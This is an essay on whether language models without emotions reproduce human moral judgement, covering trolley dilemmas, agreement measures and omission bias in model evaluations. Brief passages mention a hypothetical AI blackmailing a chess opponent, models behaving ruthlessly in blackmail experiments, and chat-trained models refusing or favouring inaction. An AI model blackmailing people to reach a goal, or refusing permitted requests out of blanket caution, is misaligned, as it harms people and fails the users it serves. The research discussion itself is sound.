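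These differences in judgement are surprisingly small and inconsistent, given how little empathy and remorse psychopaths have. People can evidently learn to distinguish the switch case from the push case with very little of either. This doesn't show that they can do it without any emotion, because psychopaths do have emotions, and Cima and colleagues allow that the ones that matter most for moral understanding may be intact.

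### Alexithymia and concern for the victim

People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings. They may know that they are upset but not whether they are angry, sad or disgusted. Alexithymia varies in degree, and unlike psychopathy it doesn't imply a tendency to exploit people. It is often accompanied by reduced empathy, perhaps because people use their own feelings as a guide to what others feel.

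*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, by Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani, examines how alexithymia affects moral judgement. Online, 331 Italian speakers filled in questionnaires about alexithymia and empathy and judged two dilemmas. One was the footbridge case, and in the other, pressing a switch would divert toxic fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. Participants rated how morally appropriate each act was from 1 to 7, giving the push an average of 2.5 and the switch 4.6.

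People who scored higher on alexithymia rated the push as more appropriate. Each extra point on the 20-to-100 scale multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.025, so ten points raised them by about 28%. Patil and Silani then tested whether reduced empathic concern, meaning less warmth and compassion for others, explained this link. They estimated how much alexithymia lowered concern and how much lower concern raised approval, and the combined indirect effect was statistically significant. The ability to take another person's point of view did not predict either verdict.

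The indirect effect was also tiny. Someone one standard deviation higher in alexithymia would rate the push about 0.015 standard deviations higher through reduced concern, or roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers measured everything at once, so they can't show that reduced concern caused the verdicts. Alexithymia may also affect ratings of the fumes case, where its estimated effect was about two-thirds as large as for the push and narrowly missed statistical significance. Patil and Silani acknowledge the limits of using a single dilemma of each kind and a sample of mostly young students.

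The study is more useful for showing which emotions might matter. People with more alexithymia reported more personal distress when others suffered but less concern for those people's welfare, and only the concern predicted disapproval of the push. If this is right, a system would need something that gave weight to the victim for its verdicts to become more human. A general counterpart of arousal or discomfort would not have that effect.

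Alexithymia is a poor analogy for a language model in another respect. In constructionist terms, alexithymic people have core affect but struggle to apply emotion concepts to it, which is roughly the reverse of a language model's position.

### Does the psychopath make moral judgements?

Suppose a psychopath says, as most people do, that pushing the man is wrong, but has no concern for him. Philosophers disagree about whether the psychopath has made a moral judgement or only reported what others call wrong. Much of the dispute is between internalists, who think moral judgements are intrinsically motivating, and externalists, who think a moral judgement motivates a person only if he also has some further desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

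Michael Smith, an internalist, holds that someone who judges an act wrong will be motivated to avoid it, at least under normal conditions. He imagines a person blind from birth who has a device that lets him feel through his skin what colour things are. This person could apply "red" reliably and still, in the view of many philosophers, not fully understand the word. Smith thinks that someone who applies "wrong" reliably but is never motivated to avoid what they call wrong may be in the same position. Tovar-Bohórquez describes a related view, held by Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, that psychopaths can state moral norms but aren't genuinely committed to them. Jesse Prinz goes further in holding that moral judgements consist of emotional dispositions, so someone without the emotions can't have the judgements.

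Externalists can point out that ordinary people sometimes stop caring. A severely depressed woman may have no inclination to help her sick aunt and still believe that she ought to. Internalists usually reply that depression isn't a normal condition, but if they excuse every failure of motivation this way, their thesis has little content left. Adina Roskies presents a harder case for internalists, that of patients with vmPFC damage. Before their injuries these patients understood moral words as well as anyone, and afterwards they still applied them to most of the same acts. It would be odd if an injury that left their language and general knowledge intact had removed their grasp of the word "wrong". The argument works less well for psychopaths, who may never have understood the word in the ordinary way, and for language models, which have no earlier emotional life for the argument to rely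 on.

Tovar-Bohórquez proposes identifying a psychopath's real moral judgements mainly from how he typically behaves, because what he says about right and wrong is often a strategic use of other people's norms. This is a sensible way to treat a known liar. As a general rule, though, it would make weakness of will impossible, because anyone who regularly broke a promise to stop drinking would count as never having thought he should stop.

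The moral/conventional task cannot reliably identify someone who uses "wrong" to mean "what people here call wrong". He should say that cruelty would be fine wherever everyone accepted it, but he may know that most people deny this and repeat their denial. If he has learned other people's answers thoroughly enough, nothing he says will distinguish him from someone who means more by the word. Whether a system that gives all the right answers is really judging therefore depends on what we require of a judgement, but we can test whether it gives those answers in new cases.

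### "All AIs are psychopaths"

Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Nerantzi quotes him because this sounds so much like an AI system, and examines the popular comparison between AI and psychopaths. She argues that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but can choose effective means to their ends. Both can also recognise other people's feelings and imitate sympathy without sharing those feelings. For example, a customer-service chatbot can detect anger and produce a soothing reply.

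Nerantzi compares only certain psychopaths with certain AI systems. By psychopaths, she means people who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive or violent, and who may do well in business. By AI, she means agents that select whatever actions best achieve a given goal. If such an agent had to win at chess, it might blackmail its opponent, because it would have nothing like guilt to deter it. She also emphasises that psychopaths are conscious human beings who can feel pain, and that their lack of moral emotion is an abnormality. On her account, AI systems lack moral emotions because they are not sentient. She adds that, unlike a person, an AI agent can't choose or reconsider its ultimate goals.

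Nerantzi is mainly interested in responsibility. Courts hold psychopaths criminally responsible because they know what they are doing and can choose otherwise. Most scholars refuse to hold AI agents responsible, partly because the agents lack moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that this reason would also excuse psychopaths. A consistent view can still treat the two differently, but it needs a reason other than missing moral emotions, for example that a machine that can't suffer can't experience punishment.

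The comparison works less well for language models trained to give caring answers. A manipulative psychopath expresses sympathy to get something, such as money or an early release. A model may express sympathy only because its training made sympathetic replies more probable, without any selfish aim. This doesn't make the model safe, since it can behave ruthlessly when someone gives it a goal and the means to pursue it, as in the blackmail experiments. But its kind words alone aren't evidence of a hidden, colder character. Nerantzi's argument is also about felt emotions, and leaves open whether a model has unfelt states that affect its behaviour in some of the ways guilt or compassion would.

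The comparison also doesn't tell us much about a model's verdicts. The psychopaths in Cima and colleagues' study mostly rejected personal harms, as other people did, but someone who hears that a chatbot is a psychopath will probably expect it to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. Human raters who reward compassionate answers could even train a model to condemn harm more strongly than people do.

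## Choose the distinctions to test and the measure of agreement

Adults with vmPFC damage reject abandoning a baby as firmly as other adults, so a model could also reject it with or without emotions. To find out whether a lack of emotion changes a model's verdicts, researchers need to test the model on distinctions that depend on emotion. They also need a measure of agreement that shows whether the model draws those distinctions, which the most popular measure often fails to show.

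### Six candidate distinctions

| Distinction | Example of a matched pair | Evidence that emotion drives the difference |
|--|--|--|
| Personal versus remote harm | Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, or dropping him through a trapdoor by pressing a distant switch | Moderate. Adults with vmPFC damage approve of more personal harms, and citalopram makes healthy people condemn them more. Results for psychopaths conflict |
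| Failed attempt versus accident | Giving a friend sugar in the belief that it is poison, or poison in the belief that it is sugar | Suggestive. Nine vmPFC patients were unusually lenient towards failed attempts, but the researchers did not measure emotion during the task |
| Vivid versus plain suffering | The same death, with or without a description of the victim's screams | Indirect. Citalopram changed verdicts only on vivid harms, which also differed from the other harms in other ways |
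| Moral versus conventional rule | Pulling a classmate's hair or talking in class, both with the teacher's permission | Contested. Disgust may make some bad manners seem like moral wrongs, but a larger study did not confirm that psychopaths fail to draw the distinction |
| Harmless taboo versus ordinary act | Eating a pet dog that a car has killed, or a hen that died the same way | Weak. People tend to condemn what disgusts them, but disgust from an unrelated source hardly changes their verdicts |
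| Action versus omission | Serving a rival a dish he is allergic to, or saying nothing when he orders it | Weak. Happiness, sadness and anger had no significant effect on the preference for inaction |

Personal harm is the best distinction to test first. The push is better compared with the trapdoor case than with the original switch case, which also differs from the push in whether the death is a means or a side effect. Failures on distinctions lower in the table would be harder to interpret. For example, a model that treats actions and omissions alike may only lack a bias that has little to do with feeling. Researchers should also include control pairs that people probably distinguish without much emotion, such as killing one person to save five and killing one to save two. A model that also fails to distinguish these has a more general problem.

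### Five standards of reproduction

A model can reproduce human moral judgement by some of these standards and fail by others:

- Same average verdict: its rating of each case is close to the average of people's ratings.
- Same differences between matched cases: if people rate the trapdoor two points above the push, so does the model.
- Same spread of opinion: it gives or predicts each answer about as often as people choose it.
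- Same causes: whatever changes people's verdicts changes the model's verdicts too, by a similar amount.
- Same verdicts on new kinds of case: the agreement extends to cases unlike any it has learned from.

The second standard matters most for distinctions that depend on affect, and the last matters most to developers, who can't collect labels for every situation in which their model will be used.

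### What a correlation of .95 leaves open

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result of this kind. The study compared people's moral ratings with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, on 464 scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from being hit by a car. The model received 16 other scenarios as examples, then rated each act from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at .95.

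This result was striking at the time, but Dillion and colleagues called it "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend so much on obvious features, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. They expected models to do worse where intuitions conflict. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

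A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. A model whose ratings were all half as extreme as people's would have a perfect correlation of 1, even though its average verdicts could differ from theirs. The bigger problem is that a model can get a high correlation from the easy cases while failing completely on the hard ones.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 cases. In 80 clear ones, people rate half at −4 and half at +4, and the model matches them exactly. The other 20 are dilemmas. People rate ten of these, which resemble the switch, at +1, and ten that resemble the push at −2. The model rates all twenty at −0.5. With h for people's ratings and m for the model's, the correlation is

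r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²] = 1284 / √(1329 × 1284) ≈ .98.

The model misses the three-point difference entirely, yet its ratings correlate with people's more closely than GPT-3.5's did. The clear cases account for 96% of the variation in people's ratings, so the dilemmas have little effect on the correlation. Even a model that got the dilemmas backwards, rating the pushes at +1 and the switches at −2, would have a correlation of .93. Average error would also be a poor test, because the first model, which rates all the dilemmas alike, is off by only 0.3 points per case. Researchers can detect the failure by subtracting one rating from the other within each pair of dilemmas, which gives a difference of 3 points for people and 0 for the model.

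Real models have shown a milder version of this fault. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, so situations that people rated very differently received identical scores. People's average ratings took 57 different values, though this comparison is a little unfair because an average over many people can take more values than a single rating.

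Newer models do better. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested four models against 727 Americans on 144 scenarios. GPT-5, since superseded, had the highest correlation, at .97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, so which model is closest to people depends on the measure. The researchers also repeatedly split the human sample into random halves, which differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario. It would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree more closely than that. On survey questions about family and gender roles, which are less clear-cut than a rescue or a murder, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with the averages of 32 countries at only .60.

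### Spread of opinion

Averages also hide disagreement. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes a dilemma about handing an employee over to smugglers to save the rest of the staff. On a seven-point scale, 29.7% of people gave this the lowest rating and 33% gave it a 5, 6 or 7. The paper reports a single score from each model, 2 from ChatGPT and 3 from Claude Sonnet.

If a model is asked the same question hundreds of times, its answers tend to be too similar to represent a population. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reported that six of the 14 psychology studies repeated with GPT-3.5 could not be analysed for this reason. In their 2026 paper, Dillion and colleagues got closer to the human spread by asking models what share of people would choose each rating, or how much people's ratings would vary.

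Asking a model to predict what share of people will condemn an act is useful, but it changes the task. A prediction of 30% reflects knowledge about people, which someone who felt nothing about the act could also have. Researchers should therefore ask for the model's own verdict and its prediction separately. It would be odd to fault the verdict for lacking spread, since a single person usually gives one answer too.

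### Familiar cases and unstable answers

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 66 of them the test cases were fixed, so the cases and people's answers to them may be in newer models' training data. Dillion and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and concluded that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised their scenarios. But a model can learn the usual verdict on a familiar type of case without memorising any particular wording.

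In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested this by changing a few words in 30 of the 2023 scenarios to change their meaning. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini gave both campaigns about 3.8. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlations between people's ratings and those of the four models tested fell from at least .97 on the original scenarios to between .46 and .64 on the new ones.

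Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the new scenarios barely make sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found the new scenarios more confusing and disagreed more about them, and after the analysis controlled for both, the models' extra error was no longer statistically significant. With their own clearer rewrites of the scenarios, the correlations were between .89 and .95. This is a good reason to discard confusing items, but the scenario about the prisoners is clear, so confusion doesn't excuse the answer to it. And with only 30 pairs, the loss of statistical significance is weak evidence that no real gap remained.

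*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) also compared old cases with new ones. Raters judged answers from six models against answers from ordinary people. On published cases, no model did worse than people on any of five tasks, such as picking out the morally relevant features. On new cases with irrelevant details added, three models did worse than people at picking out the relevant features. The largest gap was modest, equivalent to raters preferring the human answer about 59% of the time. The new cases were both unpublished and more cluttered, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop.

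A model's answers can also depend on the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of LLaMa3.1-70B's answers. Across 16 versions of the prompt, which also varied things like punctuation and order, the model gave the same answer throughout for only 12.61% of the dilemmas.

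A model's preference for a label can look like a moral preference. In the data set that Oh and Demberg checked, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more lives.

The 12.61% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Some dilemmas depended on features such as gender, about which a model may have no preference, and the models' answers were partly random, so a few might have changed even with identical prompts. When the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, the same model was right over 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels. Larger and newer models also tend to be less sensitive to format, according to benchmarks that Dillion and colleagues cite in 2026. But format seems to matter most when the choice is hard, as it is in sacrificial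 dilemmas.

### Moral Turing tests and looking beyond verdicts

In a moral Turing test, people read moral judgements and try to tell which came from a machine. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed it in 2000 as a test of moral competence. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tested 299 American adults, who first rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing the source. According to Schröder and colleagues, participants found GPT-4's evaluations more rational and trustworthy, but could recognise them because they showed less emotional engagement. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the high ratings to style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

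*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found more evidence that style matters. Participants identified the source of an answer 64% of the time when the machine was an early GPT-3.5 model and 71% when it was a later one, compared with 50% by chance. Length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. Participants were also less likely to agree with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever wrote them.

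Such a test is a poor measure of whether a model's verdicts match people's, because writing style can decide the result. A model that agreed with people about everything could fail because its writing was too neat, and a model that gave the same verdict on pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor could pass because its answers contained a few typos.

Snoswell and colleagues object to relying on verdicts. All but one of the papers they surveyed evaluate verdicts, and 52 compare them with a reference standard such as crowd workers' answers. But reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to match. Combining many people's judgements can also produce an inconsistent set of verdicts. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them,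 it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable.

This is a strong argument about what we should want from a moral adviser, but it has less force against tests of reproduction, because what people say about the footbridge is a matter of fact even if nobody knows the right answer. Requiring good justifications would also set a standard that people fail, since most of Hauser and colleagues' respondents could not explain their pattern of verdicts. But two of the survey's criticisms still apply. Researchers nearly always give the model a case with the relevant features already picked out, and none of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. Without such a check, a test can't establish that the model's verdicts have the same causes as people's.

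### A short protocol

1. Choose the distinction in advance and write new pairs of cases that differ in that one respect, along with control pairs.
2. Have a fresh sample of people rate the cases for wrongness and clarity, and drop the confusing ones before looking at the model's answers.
3. Give the model the same cases and the same question, each in a new conversation. Repeat every prompt unchanged, then vary the wording, labels and order, to separate random variation from the effects of format. Record the model's exact version and settings.
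4. Ask separately for the model's own verdict and for the share of people it expects to choose each answer.
5. Compare the differences within pairs, using the disagreement between random halves of the human sample as the limit of useful precision. Report correlations only as a supplement.
6. Where the model misses a difference, ask it who was harmed, who caused the harm and what they intended. If it gets these wrong, the failure may have nothing to do with emotion.
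7. Keep at least one kind of case back until the end, and use it to test whether the agreement extends beyond the kinds already tried.

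## Test the model on sacrificial dilemmas and failed attempts to harm

In the best-known comparison of language models with people, the models usually recommended doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and did so more often than people did. This is almost the opposite of what one might expect if the models judged like people with blunted emotion, who tend to approve of harming one person to save several.

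### Four studies of inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, all since superseded. Thirteen dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, set the best overall result against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group.

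The models were more altruistic than people in the nine group problems. In the other thirteen, they showed a stronger omission bias than people and favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a rule. The two tendencies could combine, as in the example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* of someone who hates a job that helps many people. In such questions, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

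For the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent questions. The omission bias remained, and most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" when a user asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when the user asks whether to stay. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and found both biases again. According to 404 Media, opposite wordings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

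In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version fine-tuned for chat, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong biases, so they concluded that fine-tuning for chat probably causes them. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study with a similar result, in which Centaur matched human behaviour much better than chat models did, even on new tasks.

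Three versions of one model are a small sample, and comparing them can't show which part of the chat training caused the bias. But a lack of emotion can't explain why only the chat version was biased, because none of the three versions has a body and there is no reason to think that chat training removed feelings the pretrained model had.

### Refusing to act without horror

If Greene's theory is right, a human judge without emotions should choose whichever option saves the most people, but the models in these studies often didn't. This is evidence against the popular picture of a cold, calculating machine, but only weak evidence against Greene's account of people, because the models had learned from human text and ratings.

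The models favoured inaction even when acting broke no rule. In the terms of the CNI model, this looks like a general preference for inaction rather than sensitivity to norms. It would therefore also be a mistake to infer that the models have something like human horror at killing, which should make a judge oppose killing, not action in general. A judge with only a preference for inaction would refuse to push the man off the footbridge, but would also leave a man lying on the track even if the only loss from pulling him clear were an empty truck.

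Chat training could also explain why a model's answer to the footbridge case matches most people's. Companies and raters are probably more likely to object when a chatbot recommends a harmful act than when it recommends doing nothing. A model trained on their reactions could become cautious about acting in general, and would then give the same answer as most people for a different reason.

### Inaction or the word "no"

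Omission bias is hard to measure with questions of the form "Will you do it?", because declining to act and saying "no" are the same answer. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem with 218 pairs of cases. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no". Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so the answers can't both come from a view about what is best for the deer.

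The eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 11% for the larger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but its answers were also inconsistent, because it answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs.

These rates overstate how common the problem is in ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which an AI system gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different ethical theories. The average rate was about 30% on the selected cases but 12% on a sample of the rest. The design is also flawed because inaction is always the "no" answer. A model that answered "no" to every question without understanding any of them would get the highest possible score for omission bias.

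Some models favour the word "no" itself, whether it means agreement or disagreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency outside moral cases too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several possible causes in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. He asked models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, and varied which answer came first. In other trials, he replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

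Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest apparent bias towards "no", at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. All of it came from the word "no" (0.70) and the order of the answers (0.21). With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels and no reasoning it had a marked preference (0.42) for affirming what the question proposed.

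We can therefore no longer assume that all models have the general bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025. But the newer models' judgements seem fairly stable apart from these biases. When Huang had models answer in their own words and other models classify their decisions, the classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (median .87). A rating or a free answer is a better test of whether a model would sacrifice one person than a forced choice between "yes" and "no".

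### The switch and the push

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the two classic cases to GPT-4o and o1-mini, a slightly later OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. They asked each model each question 1,000 times. The table compares the results with those from *Many Labs 2*, which asked people a slightly different question, about what is permissible.

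| Judge | Approved of the switch | Approved of the push |
|--|--|--|
| People in *Many Labs 2* (2018) | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini (2024) | 99.2% | 40.1% |

o1-mini's figure for the push would be higher if the model had always answered. It refused a third of the time, probably because of restrictions on violent content, and about 60% of its other responses were "yes". Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that models with better logical abilities may be more likely to accept utilitarian calculations, perhaps because rights are harder to put into numbers. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differed in more than reasoning ability. The prompts also named the dilemmas without describing them, so the models had to recall famous cases whose standard answers were almost certainly in their training data.

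Both models approved of the switch much more often than the push, as people do. Compared with people, GPT-4o approved of both acts less often and o1-mini approved of both more often. The patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, differ from other people on personal harms but not on impersonal ones. The models therefore seem to differ from people in their general tendency to say "yes", rather than in having lost a specific aversion to personal harm.

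Other studies find that models distinguish personal from impersonal harm. Garcia and colleagues report that two early GPT-3.5 models reproduced the difference on Greene's dilemmas. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had already judged in Persian or a foreign language. When the trolley problem offered a choice between pushing, switching and doing nothing, both models chose the switch. When the only question was whether to push, both refused, as did about 64% of the people who had read it in Persian or English.

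If a foreign language dulls emotion, a model without emotion might resemble the bilingual participants who read in a foreign language. In the footbridge case, 35% of those reading in English and 50% of those reading in Arabic were willing to push, compared with 37% of those reading in their native Persian. Both models refused, so they resembled the Arabic readers least. In other cases where language mattered, the models were often closer to the Persian readers. For example, 31% of Persian readers but only 18% of English readers gave the lowest moral rating to taking organs from a comatose patient to save five people. ChatGPT also gave it the lowest rating, 1 out of 7, and Claude gave it a 2.

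Both models also rejected selfish acts, such as keeping the money from a lost wallet. Even the patients injured as adults would be expected to reject these. The models' answers to the medical cases were more mixed. Both would take the hospital director's own son off a ventilator to save five patients, and 55.5% of participants would too. Neither would transfer him to a better hospital if that would fatally infect nurses, although 47% of participants would.

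These answers don't fit a simple preference for inaction. In the ventilator, car-crash and intensive-care cases, both models rated doing nothing at 1 or 2 out of 7. They rated three options separately in each case, and one option usually caused the harm less directly, so they weren't limited to acting or refusing. The evidence is limited because Barabadi and colleagues report only one answer from each model to each question, and they pressed the models to choose when the models declined. Still, the ratings are a reason not to infer a general reluctance to act from yes-or-no questions alone.

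### Reasoning and group discussion

If deliberation favours utilitarian answers, models should give more of them when they reason first. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), using 640 cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned before deciding saved the larger one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for models that decided first and explained afterwards.

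Samway and colleagues used another model to classify each reason the models gave as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, or deontological, such as treating people equally. Their scale runs from −1 (all reasons deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). Reasoning before the decision scored 0.05 on average, while explanations given afterwards scored 0.23. When models reasoned first, their reasons were less consequentialist, but their choices saved more people. A concern for equality partly explains this, because someone who values every life equally has a reason to save five people over one. The mismatch also means that the type of reason a model gives is a poor guide to what it will choose.

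Specialised training to reason affected decisions more consistently. In all six pairs that Samway and colleagues compared, the model trained to reason saved the larger group more often than its ordinary counterpart. But choosing which group a car hits is closer to diverting a trolley with a switch than to pushing someone in front of it, so we can't tell from these results how the models weigh an aversion to killing someone directly.

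Keshmirian and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rate dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After six rounds of discussion, the groups rated personal harm, such as pushing someone, as more acceptable than the models had alone. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings of impersonal harm did not change significantly.

Like the patients, these groups of models were more accepting only of personal harm, but the models hadn't lost any capacity. Each group consisted of copies of a model that had judged more strictly when answering by itself. Human groups also become more utilitarian after discussion, so this pattern alone can't show that a judge has blunted emotions.

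The causes may differ between people and models. For human groups, Keshmirian and colleagues cite the CNI study, which found greater sensitivity to consequences, and another study that attributes the change to reduced stress and negative emotion. The combined results for the six models resembled the CNI finding, but individual models varied. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule only when this produced the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst results, which is not a utilitarian shift. More emotional arguments did not predict the models' ratings in the way they predict people's.

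Another way to look for missing intuitions is to compare models' answers with people's quick and slow ones. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that models matched people's quick votes on dilemmas between 62% and 88% of the time, and their slow votes about as often. If the models could only imitate deliberation, they should have matched the slow votes better. But Bago and De Neys found that most people give the same answer quickly and slowly, so the comparison couldn't have revealed much of a difference.

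### Models that play a personality

Researchers have also used the CNI model to compare people with language models playing a character. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a 2026 study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues, who compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The people completed personality questionnaires, and the researchers told the models to answer as, for example, a narcissist or someone with great faith in humanity.

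Sensitivity to moral norms was lower in people with more malevolent traits and higher in those with more benevolent traits. The models reproduced the direction of these differences but exaggerated them. Their malevolent characters had almost no sensitivity to norms, unlike real people with those traits. The models also gave nearly the same answers for psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), even though the researchers had explained how these traits differ.

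This is a test of acting, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek judges when nobody assigns it a character. It does show that an instruction can produce a low sensitivity to norms. *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in the other direction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.5 made fewer utilitarian choices when they were told to be honest and humble, agreeable or conscientious. If a sentence in the prompt can make a model answer more like a psychopath or less like one, its answers don't reveal a fixed emotional deficit.

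### Why one model can look rule-bound or utilitarian

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things under different conditions. Fine-tuning is one source of variation. Samway and colleagues compared twelve versions of the same model, each trained on a different set of preferences. On the scale from deontological to consequentialist, the versions' reasons scored between 0.12 and 0.41, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Fine-tuning can therefore make the same model's arguments slightly more deontological or considerably more consequentialist, depending on which answers its trainers reward. The model's decisions changed less. The original saved the larger group 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions did so between 55% and 66% of the time.

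The wording of the question also matters. Lee and colleagues found that models showed less omission bias when told to reason or state a moral principle before answering. They showed more when told to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, perhaps because they went on to defend an initial "no". Adding information can have a larger effect. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), when the question spelled out the harm that banning a controversial user from a social media platform would prevent, people became somewhat more willing to ban the user, while some of the larger commercial models reversed their preference.

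Knowing which company developed a model only roughly predicts its verdicts. Models from different companies sometimes disagree sharply. For example, Claude rated swerving into an elderly woman to save a mother and her children 6 out of 7, while ChatGPT rated it 3. But GPT-4o and o1-mini, released four months apart by the same company, differed by 40 points on the push. When Barabadi and colleagues compared their original models with newer versions, ChatGPT-5 made the same choice as ChatGPT-4 in 82% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 71%.

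A model could therefore refuse the push when asked for a one-word answer, approve of it after discussing it with copies of itself, and justify either answer by appealing to duty. A label like "utilitarian" or "deontological" is not very informative without the model version and the prompt. The difference between a model's answers to matched cases is more informative, because a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" affects both answers. The models tested so far answer differently for personal and impersonal harm, though the difference is often larger or smaller than it is in people.

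### Failed attempts and accidents

Much less is known about how models judge failed attempts, because earlier research mostly varied other features. *MoCa* (2023) classified moral cases by features such as whether the harm was personal and whether it was a means or a side effect. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 whether an agent had intended a bad outcome, and the models' answers correlated positively with people's. But a judge can recognise a bad intention and still give it too little weight, as the vmPFC patients did.

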